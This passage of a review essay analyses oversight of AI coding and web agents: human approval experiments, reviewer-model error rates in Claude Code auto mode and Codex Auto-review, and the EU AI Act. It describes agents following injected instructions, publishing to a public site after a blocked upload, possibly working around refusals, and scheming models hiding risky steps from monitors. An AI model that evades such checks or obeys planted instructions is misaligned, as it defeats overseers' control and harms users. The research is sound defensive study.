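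They could also say that a refusal was deliberate without giving the reason. This reveals very little about the policy and removes the ambiguity that led Lim and Neo's agents to treat a protection as a fault. Neither Lim and Neo's experiment nor the one by Sankar and colleagues included this option. Lim and Neo's agents saw only an ordinary file error, while Sankar and colleagues' agents were told either only that the call had not run or which rule it had broken.

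### Telling the agent before it proposes anything

The direct test of anticipated rejection is to run one agent twice on the same tasks with the same reviewer, telling it about the reviewer in only one of the runs. None of the experiments by Sankar and colleagues, Munirathinam, or Lim and Neo includes this comparison.

Lim and Neo's second test comes closest, because they changed only a statement in the agent's instructions. But that statement announced a rule rather than a reviewer. An agent might follow a rule because it knows what the user wants, even if it expects nobody to check. If it learned only that someone would check its work, it would have to guess what that person might refuse. Lim and Neo also measured how agents reacted after the computer had refused the edit, so their result doesn't show whether the rule led agents to propose fewer forbidden edits.

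The agents in Sankar and colleagues' experiment were given each company's policy in every condition and still proposed hundreds of calls that broke it. Those agents were fairly small models, much weaker than the two that obeyed Lim and Neo's rule in every session. The policies were also longer and more complicated than Lim and Neo's single rule about read-only files.

The agents built by Yang and colleagues write a plan before changing any code, and automatic checks had repeatedly found the same omissions in these plans. One agent used the record of past failures to propose new instructions for writing plans, and a person approved them. The researchers then generated new plans for the same 40 tasks with each set of instructions. Of the 40 first drafts, 15 passed the automatic checks under the old instructions and 38 passed under the new ones.

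This is one way to carry refusals from one session to the next. The plans also seem to have improved in substance. A model that judged whether each plan was faithful to its underlying research approved 29 of the old plans and 38 of the new ones, and the number that silently left out a required element fell from four to none. However, the new instructions were based partly on failures from the same 40 tasks, so the improvement on new tasks could be smaller. The instructions also told the agent how to write a good plan, which could help even an agent that expected no review.

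A direct test would need at least three groups of otherwise identical runs. Agents in the first group would be told nothing about a reviewer, those in the second would be told that one exists, and those in the third would also be told its grounds for refusal. Someone other than the reviewer would need to judge the agents' first proposals and anything they did without asking. If agents respond by proposing better actions, harm per task should fall while they complete as many tasks as before. If they become timid, both harm per task and the number of completed tasks should fall. If they only disguise their proposals or move the risky steps to places where nobody checks, the reviewer would refuse less often but the harm would stay the same.

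## Experiments with human reviewers

Developers who let a program handle routine approvals usually keep a person available as a backup. Anthropic, for example, brings in a person after its reviewing model has refused an agent several times. For some AI systems, European law will require a person who can reject the system's output. Both arrangements depend on people noticing when they should reject something. Researchers have tested whether they do in experiments where a total of more than 1,500 people reviewed the work of AI agents.

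### What European law asks for

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

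The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second person reduces misses only if the two make different mistakes, and they may well make the same mistake when they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

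These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law.

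Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't limit how often they may fail to intervene when they should. Experiments can measure this, but so far they have mostly used coding, shopping and office tasks rather than the uses that the Act regulates.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. As they worked, an agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

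The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's own reviewing model rejected 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Model rejected | Model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the model caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A person who sees only what the model has approved may therefore add less protection than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

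The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but some of it could have occurred because the testers who reached a fiftieth request had been clicking faster all along. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Asking them less often might have prevented the decline, but their miss rate would probably still have been high.

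The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, so they may have read less carefully than they would have with their own projects at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. We can't tell which effect was larger. But even if real stakes had tripled the share of bad commands they caught, they would still have missed about six in ten.

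Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making automatic review the default. It gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the model in this study. A reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the model was the better judge. In Anthropic's earlier measurements, the model's false rejection rate on real traffic was only 0.4%, so blanket rejection probably doesn't explain its score. The 89% also depends on which dangerous commands Anthropic chose. That choice matters less for the testers' result, since clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest to recognise.

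A change in how people review proposals could help them catch more bad ones, finish sooner or feel more in control. Researchers often report these outcomes together, but one may improve without the others.

### When to ask

A user can check an agent's work after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a question of time. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but some saw no point in checking every step because they might as well do the task themselves.

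Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and R(m) is the time to find an error at step m, correct it and redo the work up to step j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed the first k steps. The sum covers steps i + 1 to j, since the first error could be at any of them. A program starts from the end of the task, where a check is always necessary, and works backwards to find the fastest schedule.

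In one shopping task, the agent has to complete eight steps. It gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it gets all eight right only 34% of the time. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user also checks after step four, the agent redoes only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If only the last step goes wrong, the agent redoes one step under either schedule, so the earlier check only adds time.

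Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task: online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They did each kind twice, once with intermediate checks on the calculated schedule and once with only a check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, though the only alternative they tried was a single check at the end.

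The experiment measured speed and preference, but it provides little evidence about catching harmful errors. The agent's mistakes included failing to replace an out-of-stock item and taking a tomato instead of an onion, and it could correct them by repeating some steps. Even so, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. The formula also assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check, but Anthropic's testers usually didn't.

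A schedule that minimises time could leave an irreversible step unchecked if the agent usually gets it right. In the branch example, the user would discover the mistaken deletion only at the next check, when redoing the step could no longer help. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks for such high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Developers probably can't rely on users to choose where checks are needed, because participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were easy, and many saw shopping as trivial although it had the highest error rate per step.

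### Letting users change the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can correct an agent's plan as well as its actions. In a simulated environment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time. The experiment compared the effects of involving users in the planning, the execution or both. Users could amend what the agent proposed at the stages they were involved in.

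User involvement improved the outcome when the plan was flawed or the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. But the power to amend plans also let users make them worse in some tasks, much as the reviewing models in Ali's experiment replaced good choices with bad ones.

He and colleagues also found that taking part demanded a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. The researchers suggest that a wrong plan can mislead people because it looks plausible. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the high share of plans that Claude Code users reject, since they may be turning down plans that don't suit their taste while accepting plausible ones that will fail.

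He and colleagues conclude that developers should fit the user's involvement to the task and the person instead of using one fixed procedure. For plan-level approval, this could mean asking users to decide on the parts of a plan they can judge, such as which flight to book, and checking the rest another way.

### Finding errors in a record of the agent's work

Many agents provide a trace, a record of their plan, actions, explanations and screenshots, which reviewers can check for mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

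In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could take over from the agent at any time. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 finished with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

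Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
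|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People did best with the list but also took longest with it. The comparison is rough because each type of summary had its own three tasks, and some of the tasks may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly.

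For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer as wrong | 271 s | 230 s |
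| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected no correct answers with the new interface, down from two. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Those who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but with so few people this could be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, though its interval just excludes zero. The new interface may therefore have made reviewers faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

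The researchers suspect that the design contributed to this confidence. A green tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, so the tick was wrong whenever the trace was wrong. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewing model to avoid a similar problem. But human reviewers seem to need some of that context. Several participants in the second study got lost when a summary separated the evidence from the steps that produced it.

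### Showing what an action would complete

Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps, as in Dhodapkar and Pishori's cases of safety drift. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice details into a report. It then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user allows the tool and trusts the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

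*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens for cases like this. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the result. In the invoice case, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice details and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to notice that this broke the instruction.

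The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six on harmless actions and six on actions that broke the user's instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
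| Statement of the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points from the log to the statement of the result, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance. The evidence is better that the statement saved time compared with the log, by about five seconds per decision. People took at least twice as long with either screen as with the short description, and found both more demanding.

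Approvals of legitimate actions also fell slightly as the screens became more detailed, so some of the apparent protection may come from people growing more suspicious of every action. General suspicion can't explain most of it, though, because approvals of unsafe actions fell by 31 points from the simplest screen to the most helpful one, while approvals of legitimate actions fell by only six.

The statement of the result made no difference when an action's violation depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files on its way out.

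The participants saw only correct statements. In real use, a program would have to track where each file came from and work out the result of sending it. The researchers tested such a program separately, and it flagged 107 of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would sometimes see no warning. They also let the program block actions itself, including those it lacked the evidence to judge. Across two agents, unauthorised effects fell from 110 to 13 in 240 attack runs, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. These figures are not directly comparable with the participants' results, but they suggest that a program able to work out the result doesn't always need to wait for a person. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a reviewer the cases where evidence is missing and stating clearly what is missing.

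### Rules that users write in advance

People could also make some decisions before the agent starts, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study with the main analyses fixed before data collection. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

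One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could allow all actions of that kind, forbid them all, or make the agent ask each time.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
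|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the task. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked fewer than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

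Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Choosing "ask" is therefore less cautious than it may look, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when the person seems likely to approve.

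The four categories were broad, which explains some of the reluctance to commit. Forbidding all spending, for example, would have stopped the agent from booking a ride that the user had requested. Forbidding it to read private information would not have blocked any task in the simulation, but participants didn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Some also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they wanted the agent to do in some example cases. They later received 56 requests for actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

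Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved more often when asked. Part of the gap in approval rates could come from selection, because people who banned a kind of action never received requests about it, and they were probably the ones most likely to refuse. Selection can't explain the lower share of blocked actions, because that figure includes everything the bans stopped. After the initial random assignment had ended, Yan recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules. The original sample gave a similar result, with a gap of 25 points, but its rule-writing group had only 16 people.

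Results from the group with the model give some idea of how much a person adds after a program has flagged an action. The model flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, plus three of the 11 that the user needed, and passed them to the participants. If it had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked all ten. Participants approved most of the needed actions among these, but also 46% of those beyond the task.

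Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% approved the call, and they may have wanted it. A public post announcing that the user was away is harder to defend, and 21% of the same group approved it, compared with 48% of the people who faced that request after writing rules.

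The data did not support either of Yan's expectations, that written rules would save time compared with deciding on every action and that they would match people's earlier preferences better than the model did. The rules reduced the number of requests, but writing them took time, and the overall saving of about 13 seconds could be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. The group that wrote rules had the least protection, but a survey of users would not have revealed this.

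### Why some reviewers miss so much more than others

The miss rates in these experiments vary widely.

| Reviewers | Share of bad proposals | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of the result | Half | 24% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study, both interfaces | Half | 46% |
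| Yan, people who approved every action | 7 in 18 | 40% |

The experiments used different tasks and different definitions of a bad proposal, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, it is surprising that Anthropic's testers did worst, because the commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous, while the people who did better often had to spot a subtle violation.

Two other differences probably explain this better than difficulty. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, whereas participants in the other studies saw bad proposals often and had reason to look for them. Each request also interrupted the testers' coding work, while judging the agent's work was the whole task in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and in the last two by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In both respects, Anthropic's study is closer to everyday work with a coding agent,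 even though the testers had nothing of their own at stake.

If so, the lower miss rates are too optimistic for everyday use. A better screen could also help less, because a clear statement of the result helps only someone who reads it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habit may become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how common violations are.

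A company could also test its own reviewers with the method from Anthropic's study, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command in place of a harmless one while they work on real projects. If it also recorded how often they refused harmless ones, it would know both error rates under real working conditions. Reviewers might become more careful once they knew about the tests, which would make the results less typical but might also improve their reviewing.

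## What deployed coding agents show

Companies that run coding agents see millions of real decisions but rarely know which ones were right, unlike researchers who plant a command they know is dangerous. The companies' figures show how often people and programs refuse an agent's proposed actions, and sometimes what the agent did next. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and OpenAI, which sells Codex, so the company that measured an automated reviewer usually also built it.

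### How users answer approval requests

Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in its August 2026 announcement that they approved 97%. The drop in rejections from 7% to 3% may mean that users became less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, and the people who rejected the most may have stopped using manual approval.

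Many actions run without an approval request because users have turned the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all requests. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow every command. Far more allow any command that starts Python or a similar language, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command beginning with "python".

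Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Its experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for this.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a smaller change or preferring another method. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The question was about interventions rather than rejected plans, but developers probably judge plans by similar standards.

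Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. A user who sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three without refusing the task. To show that people catch danger better in plans than in single actions, researchers would have to count the dangerous plans people approved.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

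Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may reflect how they are counted. When a user who approves each action refuses a bad one, that doesn't count as an interruption. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months is also an unusually heavy user, and people who distrusted the agent may have given it up earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person's habits change.

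Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and irreversible, since the server's branches would be gone before the user could react. Interrupting also seems to serve a different purpose from approval. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the top five reasons.

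The agent also stops on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of the cases where it stopped, it asked for approval or confirmation, and in 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches. An agent that asks selectively can give its reviewer information, as in Tong's example of the warehouse robot, but only if it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not do so.

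Perhaps few actions need approval in advance. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from software that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged which calls were irreversible, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers' software did with them.

### What developers say about their own approvals

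University researchers who do not sell coding agents ran two surveys of developers in 2026. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked how often respondents approve each of seven kinds of action without looking closely. Some 64% said they often do this for at least one kind, while 21% said they often do it for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services.

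Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers is 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Code review can't replace reviewing actions, because a command that deletes a database or sends a file to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

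Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without looking closely, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may itself lead to incidents, so the gap doesn't show that knowing about them makes people less careful.

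Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how careful people are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read requests carefully.

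Neither survey used a random sample. Wu, Wermke and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and Salerno and colleagues recruited through their contacts and online communities. The surveys are therefore better evidence that hurried approval is common than of its exact rate.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a setup that handles medical data. Sessions started by a script still began with manual approval. Unless users change the setting, a program now makes most of the approval decisions they used to make.

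An action can go through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code checks its allow rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once, and so do commands that the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it goes ahead. The user can inspect such edits later through version control, which records every change to a project.
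3. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Its quick first check lets most of these actions run.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the slower check decides. It applies more than twenty rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user has authorised.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model can judge the script's contents because writing the file was an action. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

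The model's instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user permits it, and they don't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent. Because the second agent gets its instructions from the first, everything it does can look as if a user had requested it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible. When the second agent finishes, the reviewing model examines everything that agent did. If the model finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

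### How often auto mode errs

Anthropic measured errors after the quick check alone and after both checks.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second check re-examines only flagged proposals, so it reduces false rejections but increases misses, as any such cascade does. The rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% represents only about five of the 52 real cases, so its true size is very uncertain, but the same pattern appears in the much larger sample of invented leaks.

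The 52 cases come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed actions look more innocent, the model probably misses more than 17% of all overreaching actions. The rates could also differ outside Anthropic, where users may give their agents different work.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approval, but arguably worse for those who carefully check every action. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

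By then Anthropic had given the reviewing model more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the model's input now includes what would be lost, and before an agent publishes code, it includes whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the model should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

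### After a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present because a script started the session, the program ends. With a miss rate of 17%, a bad action would get through within three independent attempts 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts in the same conversation usually involve the same misleading evidence of consent. Mistaken refusals should rarely trigger the limit of twenty, since at a false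 rejection rate of 0.4% an agent would need about 5,000 actions to reach it.

It's hard to tell from the refusals in deployment how many were correct. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have had at least one refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if every session had 26 actions, a false rejection rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce a refusal in about 10% of them.

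Users may also be unable to tell how an agent has responded to a refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. The researchers suggest that tools should let users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out everything that would require the password.

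### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Error rates describe single decisions, but users care more about the harm that remains at the end. Anthropic's closest measurement of that harm uses sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

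Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Manual sessions also had higher rates of unrequested harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. The percentages would then mean 63 sessions with serious harm under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall despite its much lower share. Auto mode could also have done better, but Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total for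 each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional in those months. Anthropic had advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. If people followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on live databases, where an agent can do serious harm regardless of who reviews its actions. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a broad allow rule without anyone seeing them.

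The result is consistent with the experiment on testers, though complete disagreement would have been surprising. But it doesn't show that switching the same user on the same project to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half. To show that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users or sessions to a mode and count harm in all of them.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review examines only the actions for which Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox. The snapshot of 10,000 internal actions from Trębacz and colleagues illustrates how few those are:

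| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused | 7 |
| Agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the agent interrupted the user three times, instead of the 720 times it would have under manual approval. This fits OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. The proportions depend on the task and on how tightly a company restricts the sandbox.

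In a separate measurement, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals of requests that the user had approved without understanding them, so 0.9% is not a false rejection rate.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's ability to catch bad actions mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of actions that resulted from hostile instructions planted in material the agent had read. The second rate covers three kinds of attack. It fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

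Auto-review caught 96.1% of a harder set of test sessions. A session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even a harmless one. These figures don't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which caught 83% of real overreaching actions, because the two companies used different cases.

The two companies' retry limits work differently in long sessions. An agent that made five acceptable requests after each refused one would never reach Auto-review's limit of three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, because any 50 consecutive reviews would include at most nine refusals. Anthropic's limit of twenty refusals applies to the whole session, so it would eventually stop this agent. But a very long, mostly harmless session could also reach twenty, because Anthropic's count, unlike Codex's, includes old refusals.

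A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. OpenAI still sends the retry to the reviewer, along with the user's approval, and the reviewer may refuse again if the company's policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of refusal. An organisation can therefore use the reviewer to restrain its own staff as well as the agent.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in their illustration took place. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that no user had authorised.

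### Tests by people outside the two companies

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones auto mode had missed. Anthropic then improved the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more context. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure slightly overstates the improvement, since Anthropic had seen some of those attacks.

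Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that reach an agent through material it reads, such as a web page with hidden instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without each company's reviewer.

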